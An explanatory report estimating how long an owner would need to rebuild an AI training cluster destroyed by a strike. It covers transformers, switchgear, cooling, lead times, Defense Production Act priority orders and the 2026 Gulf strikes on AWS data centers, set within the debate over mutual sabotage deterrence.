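# How long it takes to replace a destroyed AI cluster: accelerators, transformers, power equipment and buildings

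## What is lost when an AI cluster is destroyed

An AI training cluster is a large set of accelerators (chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, built for training and running AI models) joined by a fast network so that they can work on one training run. The largest clusters fill whole campuses, draw as much electricity as a city and cost tens of billions of dollars. If a strike destroys one, its owner has to buy, build and connect replacements before training can resume at the old scale. The strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 gave owners a practical reason to work out what they would need and how long it would take. Replacement time also matters to a debate about deterrence, because a threat to destroy a rival's computing power is a weak deterrent if the rival can soon replace it.

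### From the transmission line to the chip, and back out as heat

Transmission lines bring electricity to a large site at a voltage far too high to distribute around the campus. A high-voltage transformer, which the industry calls a large power transformer, lowers the voltage, commonly to between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear (breakers, switches and protective relays) then routes the power to different parts of the campus and cuts off any part that develops a fault.

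Challa, Zhou and Jhala (2026), in *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers*, divide everything downstream of that point into "power pods", repeated blocks that each serve a few megawatts of computing equipment. In each pod, a smaller transformer lowers the voltage again and a switchboard passes the current on. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) steadies the current and carries the load on batteries through the first moments of an outage. If the outage lasts, a standby generator, typically diesel, starts and an automatic transfer switch moves the pod to it. Power distribution units then feed the racks, the cabinets that hold the accelerators.

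Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 accelerators and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the rack to a separate stream of water. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, then move the heat from that water into the outside air or into a second loop of water that partly evaporates in a cooling tower. Without chillers, the owner cannot train models even with new accelerators and power.

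Challa and colleagues at the US Argonne National Laboratory used this layout to calculate how much equipment two sizes of site would need, using pods of 2.5 megawatts (MW). The design allows about 1.5 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformer capacity for each megawatt of computing.

| Equipment | 100 MW site | 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MVA high-voltage transformers | none | 4 |
| 50 MVA high-voltage transformers | 4 | 20 |
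| Pod transformers | 40 | 200 |
| Standby generators | 40 | 200 |
| Automatic transfer switches | 40 | 200 |
| Low-voltage switchboards | 40 | 200 |
| UPS modules | 160 | 800 |
| Battery cabinets | 160 | 800 |
| Power distribution units | 480 | 2,400 |

These are planning estimates, and a real site will differ. After a total loss, the owner would have to order a handful of very large transformers and hundreds or thousands of smaller items that repeat from pod to pod. The owner can bring pods back in batches as the smaller equipment arrives. One in four of the high-voltage transformers in the table is a spare, so the site could run at full load with three-quarters of them, but it would have no reserve until the rest arrived.

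### The scale of current sites

The largest AI data center in operation in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, at about 1,037 MW, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, followed at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses, Colossus 2 would draw roughly 1,320 MW at its peak. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the actual order of the top three could be different.

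Megawatts are an imperfect measure of an owner's loss because accelerators differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the largest site by computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power. An owner who replaces old chips with newer ones may therefore recover the lost capacity with fewer racks and a smaller electricity supply.

Colossus 2 is an example of how much a large AI cluster costs. SpaceXAI owns it, and Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site cost $35.8 billion and holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s (the H100 is an older Nvidia accelerator used as a common unit). The owner's stock-market filing points to about 440,000 actual processors. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists construction costs of $10 million to $12 million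 per megawatt in Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas. At that rate, the buildings and plant for the site's 946 MW would cost around $10 billion, leaving roughly $25 billion for accelerators and the equipment around them. This split is rough, but it agrees with Epoch AI's general finding that IT equipment is the biggest expense in a data center. It doesn't show which part takes longest to replace, because a missing inexpensive part can delay the use of an expensive one.

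By the Argonne counting rule, a site of this size would need 379 pods and 379 standby generators. Colossus 2 departs from this design. To get power quickly, its owner installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and added a large battery facility next to the building. The plan for the Abilene site was also to start on its own gas generation and connect to the grid later. If a destroyed site made its own electricity, its power plant may also need to be replaced.

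### Why replacement time matters for deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons no rival could counter, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on that state's promise to behave well, so the paper expects them to threaten sabotage against any project that looks close to success. It argues that this threat could restrain everyone, given clear warnings and some mutual transparency, and calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

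Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang considered physical strikes likely unnecessary. A cyberattack can ruin a training run and leave the plant standing, in which case the victim has no transformers to replace. Replacement time matters for physical strikes, which are the more severe threat and the one where the owner's loss is easiest to estimate.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state disables a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent danger. The comparison with mutual assured destruction can therefore mislead, since a nuclear threat works by punishment. Under MAIM, the target loses the project for as long as it stays down. Losing it for three years is a heavy threat, but if the owner is back at work in two months, a determined government might accept the risk and carry on.

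Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that destroyed data centers can be rebuilt and that training can move to other facilities. They also estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025. The leader's margin sets a rough threshold, because a shorter delay leaves the leader ahead, provided the rival does not speed up in the meantime.

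Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also uses a six-month threshold, counting sabotage by China as meaningful only if it delays American AI development by at least that long. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that China would cause such a delay if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. This estimate depends on both China's willingness to act and the length of the delay that would follow. Evidence about factories, construction and spare capacity can help estimate only the length of the delay.

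Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American research institute, raised a different objection. They argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its own AI program, because it loses the program either way. Fast replacement strengthens this objection, since a state that races and is struck loses only some months, while a state that halts gives up the whole program. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival who refuses to stop, because it steers the rival towards less risky methods and forces it to spend on protection. This seems right, but an owner who could rebuild in a season has less reason to pay for protection. More importantly for recovery time, they also argue that advanced AI chips depend on easily disrupted suppliers, so a powerful state could cut off a rival's deliveries for months or even years. If this is right, a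 state could lengthen its rival's recovery without attacking the site again.

### Restart time, parity time and setback

Rebuilding a cluster and moving its work elsewhere take different amounts of time, so "recovery" needs more than one definition. Restart time is the time from the strike until the project is training again, on any hardware at any site. Parity time is the time from the strike until the owner has restored the lost computing capacity. The setback is the delay the strike causes in reaching a given milestone, such as a finished model.

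None of these is the same as lost training. During a run the project saves checkpoints, copies of the model from which it can resume. If a recent one survives, the strike wipes out only the work done since then, some hours or perhaps a few days. (If every copy was in the destroyed building, the project loses the entire run. Keeping copies at another site is cheap insurance against that.)

Suppose a strike destroys a cluster when its current run has four months left. The owner loses six hours of training. It resumes the run at another site after one month (the restart time), on accelerators that provide half the lost capacity, and replaces the cluster after twelve months (the parity time). The remaining four months of work take eight months at half speed, so the run ends nine months after the strike instead of four, a setback of five months.

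Now let the second site provide only a tenth of the lost capacity. In the eleven months before the new cluster opens, the project gets through 1.1 months' worth of work, and it needs another 2.9 months at full speed afterwards. The run ends 14.9 months after the strike, a setback of 10.9 months. Whenever the run is too long to finish on the substitute hardware, the setback comes out as

$$S = (1-s)P + sR$$

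where $P$ is parity time, $R$ is restart time and $s$ is the share of the lost capacity that the substitute hardware provides. With no substitute at all the setback equals parity time. The more the owner can find elsewhere, the closer it falls towards restart time.

The formula makes two simplifications, one that can overstate the loss and one that can understate it. It treats the new capacity as arriving all at once, but an owner who opens one hall at a time gets some of it earlier. It also measures the project against a fixed target. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it more than triples during the twelve months of the example. An owner who uses a year's deliveries to restore the old capacity can't also use them to grow. Colossus 2 is due to reach about 1,531 MW in early 2027, so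 restoring 946 MW by then would bring its owner to parity but leave it well behind its own plan. For a milestone that needs the larger site, the setback can be longer than the parity time.

### The claim to test

The argument for deterrence by destroying compute depends on the claim that replacement time, not lost training, determines the size of the setback. The part about lost training is fairly secure as long as a checkpoint survives, but the part about replacement time is much less so. It holds where $s$ is small, and weakens as the owner gains access to other accelerators, whether its own, rented or requisitioned by a government. It also requires replacement to be slow, which the record of new construction leaves quite uncertain.

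Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data center, against 5 to 10 years for the work on the grid side. Colossus 2 was built much faster. Epoch AI's satellite record shows land clearing at the end of February 2025 and the first 239 MW of computing in place by mid-October. The site reached 946 MW in June 2026, less than sixteen months after the clearing. An owner rebuilding after a strike might be faster still, since it already has the land and perhaps a usable grid connection. But Colossus 2 was built beside an existing building, and its owner may have ordered equipment before the land was cleared. A strike comes without warning, so the wait for every transformer and accelerator begins on the day of the loss unless the owner has spares or has already placed orders.

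## How to estimate the time to recovery

An owner can use the critical-path method, a standard technique in construction planning, to estimate how long it will take to replace a destroyed cluster. The planner lists every task, notes which tasks must finish before others can start, and finds the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest. This chain, called the critical path, determines the finishing date, so speeding up tasks outside it does not bring the date forward.

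### From the survey to full load

Crews first make the site safe. They put out fires, isolate damaged circuits, deal with leaking fuel and coolant, and check that the structure will hold before anyone else goes in. Engineers then classify each piece of equipment as usable, repairable or lost. They need to test the equipment as well as inspect it, because smoke, water or shock can ruin a machine that looks intact. They put the repairable and lost items on one list, with a repair time for each repairable item and a delivery time for each replacement.

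It makes sense to start the survey with the items that take longest to replace. Finding one more usable high-voltage transformer may bring the recovery date forward by months, while finding a few hundred more working accelerators may not change it at all. The owner can start buying before the survey is finished. If a hall is clearly destroyed, the owner can place orders to replace it in the first week, using the original drawings.

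The owner then gets a lead time, the time from order to delivery, for each lost item and notes what has to be in place before crews can install it. Racks need a finished hall, and chillers need power before anyone can test them. The owner also lists scarce parts inside the equipment. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how a small bushing for the tap changer, the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage, can delay delivery of a high-voltage transformer.

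Orders that go out on the same day run side by side. The owner waits for the slowest delivery, then for installation, then for commissioning, in which engineers test each machine alone and finally all of them together under load. A first estimate of the parity time $P$ is therefore

$$P \approx \text{survey} + \text{longest delivery} + \text{installation} + \text{commissioning}$$

The table below uses invented lead times to show the method. "Slack" is how much later an item could arrive without delaying the site.

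| Item | Invented lead time (months) | Slack (months) |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | 20 | 0 |
| Switchgear | 14 | 6 |
| Standby generators | 12 | 8 |
| Building repairs | 10 | 10 |
| Accelerators | 9 | 11 |
| Chillers | 8 | 12 |

Suppose that the survey takes one month, installation two and commissioning two. Transformers have the longest lead time, at 20 months, so the estimate is 1 + 20 + 2 + 2 = 25 months. Adding up all the lead times would wrongly give 73 months, or 78 with the other stages, which is more than three times as long. Lead times should be added only for tasks that must follow one another. For example, if the owner could not order chillers until the building repairs had finished, those two tasks would take 18 months together, still less than the wait for transformers.

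In this example the owner could pay a large premium to get its accelerators in three months instead of nine and recover no sooner. The wait for accelerators delays recovery only if it is longer than the wait for the building and power equipment they need. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that in ordinary construction the chips typically arrive at the end of the building work. If they arrive before the power does, they sit in a warehouse.

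Owners can check an estimate built from a parts list against the time whole projects have taken. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from project approval to running chips in the United States at about 24 months, and the first phase of the Abilene site took 13 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that large operators order the items with the longest delivery times well before they put up a building, so those 24 months may not include all of the wait for equipment. An owner whose parts list gives an estimate of six months has probably left something out.

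### Late deliveries and slow commissioning

Estimates often go wrong after the equipment arrives. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for Nebius, a cloud company, in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers stretched this to six. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the shell went up remarkably fast, but fitting it out with mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer. A satellite image from mid-December showed crews still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW. They estimate that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

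Late deliveries delayed DataOne by about two months, and installation and commissioning added another four or five. An estimate that stopped at the last delivery would have missed most of the overrun. The first 25 MW was available from about October.

Average lead times cause trouble too. Large transformers are often custom units, and an average over other buyers' orders says little about one particular design. Even a good average for the right design would be too optimistic when a site needs several units, since the last one to arrive sets the date. Take the 500 MW layout from the Argonne laboratory, which has four 250 MVA transformers, and suppose that each has an 80% chance (another invented figure) of arriving by month 20. If delays are independent, the chance that all four arrive by then is

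$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

However, one of the four units is a spare, and the chance that at least three arrive on time is about 82% if delays are independent. They are unlikely to be independent if all four units come from the same factory. If either all four are late or none is, the chance is 80% with or without the spare. An owner should therefore ask for a quotation on its own specification and use a range of dates in the calculation instead of a single date.

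### Lost training against lost capacity

Suppose a training run had 60 days left when the strike came, and a day-old checkpoint survived at another site. The owner has to repeat the lost day, so 61 days of training remain. If it can resume at once on half the lost capacity, the work takes 122 days and the run ends 62 days late. Two of those days come from repeating the lost day at half speed, and the other 60 from the missing capacity.

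The result changes if the run was 100 days old and every copy was destroyed with the building. The owner then has 160 days of training to do, which take 320 days at half capacity, and the run ends 260 days late. Lost training accounts for 200 of those days, so for this owner the claim that replacement time determines the setback is wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

If the owner has no other hardware, replacement time again accounts for most of the delay. In the example above, the owner waits 25 months, about 760 days, before it can train, and then needs the same 160 days of training. It finishes 860 days late, and 100 of those days are due to the lost training.

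These cases follow two formulas. Let $D$ be the training lost and $W$ the training that remained, both in days at full capacity. As before, $s$ is the share of lost capacity that substitute hardware provides and $R$ is the restart time. If the run finishes on the substitute hardware, the setback is

$$S = R + W\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right) + \frac{D}{s}$$

If the run lasts until the new cluster opens, the lost training simply adds to the earlier formula:

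$$S = (1-s)P + sR + D$$

Lost training therefore matters most when the owner has lost its checkpoints but has plenty of hardware elsewhere. The formulas may somewhat overstate the time needed to repeat a run, because the team already knows which settings worked and may avoid some of the failures and pauses of the first attempt. The formulas do not determine how an owner resumes on other hardware or how much of it is available.

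### Why a published lead time is not a forecast

A published lead time applies to a new order at the back of the queue. It includes the time to make and ship the item and the wait for a place in the factory's schedule, and the wait can be the larger part. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have filled their main equipment lines three to four years ahead.

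An owner that gets to the front of the queue still has to wait for the equipment to be made. Suppose 11 of the 20 months for transformers in the worked example are spent in the queue. Without that wait, the transformers arrive after nine months, but the switchgear still takes 14 and becomes the governing delivery. The site recovers in 19 months instead of 25, so getting the transformers 11 months sooner saves only six months overall. To save more, the owner would also have to move up the queue for switchgear.

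The owner of a destroyed cluster could try to buy another customer's manufacturing slot. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% up front for a slot, and when an order is cancelled the manufacturer gives the slot to the next buyer in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The owner therefore can't count on getting a cancelled slot, and would have to make a deal with the holder, with the manufacturer's consent, before the holder gives the slot up. The equipment would also have to suit the site's voltage and layout.

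The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggests what such a slot might be worth. For a 100 MW data center in the United States, a three-month delay costs about $178 million over the life of the site, and a one-year delay about $550 million. The owner of a destroyed cluster could therefore afford to pay a great deal for a slot. But a seller that was ready to build would lose a similar amount by waiting, so the likeliest sellers are projects that can't yet use what they have ordered. For example, Knuhtsen and colleagues expect an Oracle campus in New Mexico to slip to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline, and a project delayed like that might sell any equipment it had on order. Purely speculative projects would have nothing to sell, because most of them never placed orders.

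An owner with other sites under construction can divert equipment from them. Large operators order transformers and switchgear early, so they may have units at every stage of manufacture. But diversion moves the shortage to another site, and the owner's total capacity recovers sooner only if the diverted item would otherwise have stood idle, which could well be the case. For example, a transformer meant for a hall that won't open for a year might immediately bring a building full of surviving accelerators back into use. Diversion could also help a project that needs one very large cluster more than two smaller ones.

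A manufacturer may also rearrange its schedule or add shifts out of goodwill for a customer that buys from it every year. But other customers have contracts too, and a favour to one delays another. Without a written commitment, a planner should leave this help out of the main estimate and treat it as a possible improvement.

The owner of a destroyed cluster could also wait longer than the published lead time. If an attack destroyed several sites, their owners would all be competing for the same production slots, perhaps alongside electricity companies repairing the grid.

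### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

US law lets the government move some orders ahead of others, which can change how long an owner waits for a delivery. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, federal agencies can attach a priority rating to an order. Rated orders take preference over unrated ones when a company can't meet all its delivery dates, as Russell (2025) explained to Congress in *Defense Production Act* on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Title I also permits allocation orders, which control how a whole market distributes a scarce material, service or facility.

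An AI company can't give its own purchases a priority rating. It would need government backing, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security decide which programs may use ratings. The Department of Commerce administers the system for industrial resources, which would presumably cover most data center equipment, and the Department of Energy runs a separate one for energy. The legal definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so the government could make a case for a rating if it considered the cluster important enough, even if the cluster did no military work.

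According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the law also requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Large transformers might pass that test easily, but it is harder to say whether a particular company's accelerators would.

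Agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, nearly all for military goods. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500, nearly half of them for natural disaster recovery supplies. Those ratings are probably the closest precedent for a struck data center. The government issued one allocation order in that period, for scarce medical supplies such as protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

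Russell gives no delivery times for these orders. Even the total is uncertain, because the Department of Defense estimated it from a rough count of the contracts it had awarded. This evidence is not a good basis for subtracting a fixed number of months from a rated order's lead time. A planner can instead calculate a later date from the published lead time and an earlier date from manufacturing and shipping time alone. In the worked example, recovery would take between 19 and 25 months if the transformer order were rated.

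The earlier date may be out of reach for several reasons. Title I applies to companies in the United States, and much of the country's grid equipment comes from abroad. A rating gives no advantage over other orders with the same rating, and after an attack the armed forces would place many of their own. Companies also have to pass the rating on to their suppliers, since a transformer factory with a rated order still has to wait for its bushings. GAO found that companies did not always understand this duty.

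Companies could also agree among themselves who should get equipment first. Title VII of the Act allows voluntary agreements of this kind and gives participants some protection from antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set one up for medical supplies in 2020, but mandatory waiting periods helped delay it until too late to have much effect on the pandemic response. Owners who wanted such an agreement for transformers would have to arrange it before a strike.

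The government's 2026 actions on grid equipment used a different part of the law, Section 303 of Title III, which funds more production but does not move anyone's order forward. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), President Trump declared transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, protective relays, the steel for transformer cores and other grid equipment essential to national defense. Section 303 authorises the Secretary of Energy to make purchases, promise future purchases and give manufacturers financial support. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the determination and others issued with it on 20 April don't directly require companies to do anything.

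Little of the money seems to have gone to making grid equipment so far. Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025 for purchases under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists about $590 million of planned spending, including up to $425 million to upgrade coal power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The only grid project is Appalachian Power's two-year plan to add transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia, for up to $50 million. None of the projects is a transformer or switchgear factory. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that expanding production can take two to three years, so factories funded now could shorten the queue for an owner whose cluster is destroyed in 2029 but would do little for one who loses a cluster next year.

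The Act itself may lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) postponed its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding package that became law in early September. Congress let the Act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A bill to renew it until 2031 would also limit Title I to declared emergencies. That limit might not hinder the owner of an attacked cluster much, since a President would very likely declare an emergency after an attack on American soil.

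A lapse at the wrong moment would be a bigger problem. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, although they could arguably still place rated orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating. An owner relying on a rating would then need an agency that already had such a contract for the right equipment.

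## How long damaged data centers have taken to recover

Few large data centers have suffered serious damage, so there are few cases to check a recovery estimate against. In the most relevant case, on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. Eight months later, AWS had not announced a return to normal service in either country.

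### The damage in the Gulf

AWS groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. The zones are physically separate but within about 100 kilometres of each other. If one building fails, others nearby take over its work, usually without customers noticing. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so backup plans that relied on moving work between zones failed.

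*Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) says that AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and that water from firefighting did further damage at some sites. At the first site to burn, the fire department shut off the main power supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

Volný's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) describes an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. According to the document, a direct hit on one facility in Dubai put 14 racks of servers out of action and affected five more. Water got into the building and the cooling failed. A second facility had an indirect hit and a small fire, although AWS had said publicly that drones struck both UAE sites directly.

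Nineteen racks is a small loss for a large data center. If the count is about right, AWS could have replaced the servers fairly quickly, and the building, power and cooling more likely caused the long delay. But the count may be early, and it covers only some kinds of equipment. AWS later failed to recover any of the data held only in one of the UAE zones, which suggests the full damage was worse.

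### How AWS's estimates changed

AWS's public estimates grew quickly in the first two days and then disappeared for eight weeks.

| Date of statement | What AWS expected | Days since the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to reconnect the first zone | 0 |
| 2 March, morning (US time) | At least a day | 1 |
| 2 March, night (US time) | A "prolonged" recovery | 1 |
| 30 April | Several months | 60 |
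| 15 September | No completion date | 198 |

AWS estimated that recovery would take "at least a day" before anyone had surveyed the building. This was a minimum, so it was never strictly wrong, but it would have badly misled a customer who took it as a forecast. By the next morning AWS had a list of the work needed, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*: repairs to the facilities, cooling and power systems, coordination with local authorities, and checks that staff could work safely. That night AWS dropped the estimate and said the physical damage would prolong the recovery, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

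AWS then went a long time without public updates, partly because it was updating affected customers directly. It began doing so on 4 March, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), the incident log of a software company whose services run on AWS. Citing an internal memo, Kantrowitz (2026) reported on 3 April in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* that each region had one zone completely out of service and another that worked but was impaired. AWS had no timeline for a return to normal operations.

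The memo also told employees to give both regions a lower priority and to keep the remaining capacity free for customers who were moving out. This is sensible for a cloud company with data centers around the world, but it makes AWS's recovery time a poor guide to how fast an owner could repair a site it badly needed.

### Further damage in Bahrain

Drone activity nearby disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March while it was still recovering, though AWS did not confirm whether a building had been damaged (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026). On 1 April another Iranian strike caused a fire at a company's facility, according to Bahrain's interior ministry, which did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike,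 reports say*, 2026). The loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

Sources disagree about what happened on 30 April. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, a CNN report (Goldman, 2026), refers to an "initial" attack on the Bahrain data center that day. This is almost certainly a mistake, because AWS had already reported damage in Bahrain at the start of March. On 30 April, AWS posted a notice, which was its first official dashboard update since the initial outages, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*.

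Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that an Amazon spokesperson had confirmed the notice concerned the problems that began in March. Tom's Hardware put the last reported strike in early April and described an uneasy truce at the time of the notice. The notice itself may have started the confusion about a new attack. Another Reuters report, by Tanna, quoted the notice's description of damage to both regions and added that Amazon had not immediately answered a question about whether drones had hit its facilities, which a reader could easily have taken for news of a new attack.

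Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles in a later attack on 21 July. Nobody had independently verified the claim that day, according to Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Goldman later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage, and Amazon declined to comment. The region had already been offline since April, but the July attack could have destroyed repairs and surviving equipment. This makes it hard to use Bahrain's total downtime to measure how long one round of damage takes to fix.

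### The position at the end of October 2026

On 15 September, AWS told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. In the UAE, the loss covered data held only in one zone, and work continued on the other two, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was replacing the damaged UAE infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months". In Bahrain, it had lost all data that customers kept only in that region, and it put off its next update until early 2027.

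EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), published on 26 October, still gave these as AWS's latest statements. Three days later, The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Amazon had "struggled to repair" its sites. Recovery in the UAE will therefore take at least eight months, and the final figure is unknown. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) had interpreted the April notice to mean nearly half a year of disruption in total, a point the UAE region passed around the end of August.

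AWS has not explained which repairs took longest. Volný points to the renewed attacks and to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. But EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf continued without broad stoppages, although shipping and supply problems delayed some of them. An Oracle executive told The National that the company had added "a couple" of data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia over the previous six months.

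The comparison makes it unlikely that the war stopped all construction. Oracle had probably ordered its equipment long before, whereas Amazon needed to replace equipment it had not expected to lose. Amazon may also have held back some spending while attacks were still possible. Without Amazon's order dates and repair schedule, we cannot tell how much of the eight months came from waiting for equipment rather than from Amazon's decision to delay.

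### Restored service and restored buildings

Some of Amazon's customers recovered almost at once. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced full service the next day, according to Volný. Amazon said in its March statement, *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, that a large number of customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Most Bahrain customers had moved before the region went fully offline in April, The Times of Israel reported in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

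Recovery took one day for Careem and eight months for the region. Careem's figure resembles a training project's restart time. The region's figure is closer to parity time, although AWS could in principle restore the lost capacity in a different building. A company reported to be "back online" the day after an attack may therefore have been using a data center that is still in ruins.

Moving was harder for customers whose data had to stay in the country. Christian notes that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers under such rules could not legally restore their services abroad, so they had to wait for the local data centers to recover. A government that kept its most sensitive AI work within its borders could face the same problem if it had no second site in the country.

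Customers also needed a copy of their data outside the lost zones. Without one, they could not restore it in another region, however much computing power they rented. A training project would likewise need a copy of its checkpoints elsewhere. Careem's overnight move is weak evidence that an AI company could do the same, because a delivery company needs only a small share of a cloud provider's servers, while a frontier training run might need hundreds of thousands of accelerators in one cluster.

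### Recovery after accidents

Three accidents show how recovery goes when nobody is attacking the site.

| Accident | Damage | First estimate | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud data centers, Strasbourg, March 2021 | Fire destroyed one building and part of a second, and cut power to two others | 5 to 9 days to restart all but the destroyed building | Surviving equipment returned in stages over several weeks; neither burnt building reopened |
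| Government data center, Daejeon, South Korea, September 2025 | Battery fire destroyed 96 computer systems and forced a shutdown of hundreds more | About 4 weeks for the 96 destroyed systems | About 3 months for all 709 systems |
| North Hyde substation, London, March 2025 | Transformer fire cut one of Heathrow Airport's power supplies | Airport closed for a full day | Some flights that evening, normal operations the next day |

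OVHcloud, a French cloud company, lost a building to fire on the night of 10 March 2021. Its founder, Octave Klaba, at first hoped to restart a second building, which had partly burnt, and two others that had only lost power. On 19 March batteries in the partly burnt building began to smoke, and staff evacuated the site. Klaba then gave up on reopening that building and had its usable servers moved elsewhere. This later problem changed the recovery plan, which is a good reason to allow for a second damage survey.

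OVHcloud assembles its own servers, so it could quickly build thousands of replacements and install them at its other sites. But the owner of a destroyed training cluster would depend on outside suppliers for its accelerators. As in the Gulf, some customers who had no copy of their data outside the burnt buildings lost it permanently.

The fire in Daejeon began on 26 September 2025, while workers were moving the backup power system's lithium-ion batteries. South Korea's interior ministry decided to rebuild the destroyed systems at a cloud facility in Daegu, and estimated that it would take two weeks to prepare the equipment and two more to set up the systems. The last services came back at the end of December. Recovery took about three times as long as planned, even though the Daegu facility was already operating.

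Part of the trouble was that officials did not know exactly what they had lost. They first counted 647 affected systems, then raised the count to 709 after recovering the software that held the full inventory. An owner can avoid this by keeping its equipment list and drawings at another site. The fire also destroyed about 858 terabytes of government employees' files, which had no outside backup.

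Heathrow's case is different because the airport could use two other grid connections instead of waiting for repairs. Its engineers spent much of the day rearranging the internal network and restarting systems so that the terminals could draw on those connections, and the airport reopened a few hours earlier than first estimated. Britain's National Energy System Operator later traced the fire to moisture in a transformer bushing, the insulated part through which the conductor enters the tank. The airport's quick reopening does not show how long it takes to replace the transformer. A data center might recover as fast from the loss of a substation if it had a second, large enough grid connection and its own equipment was intact.

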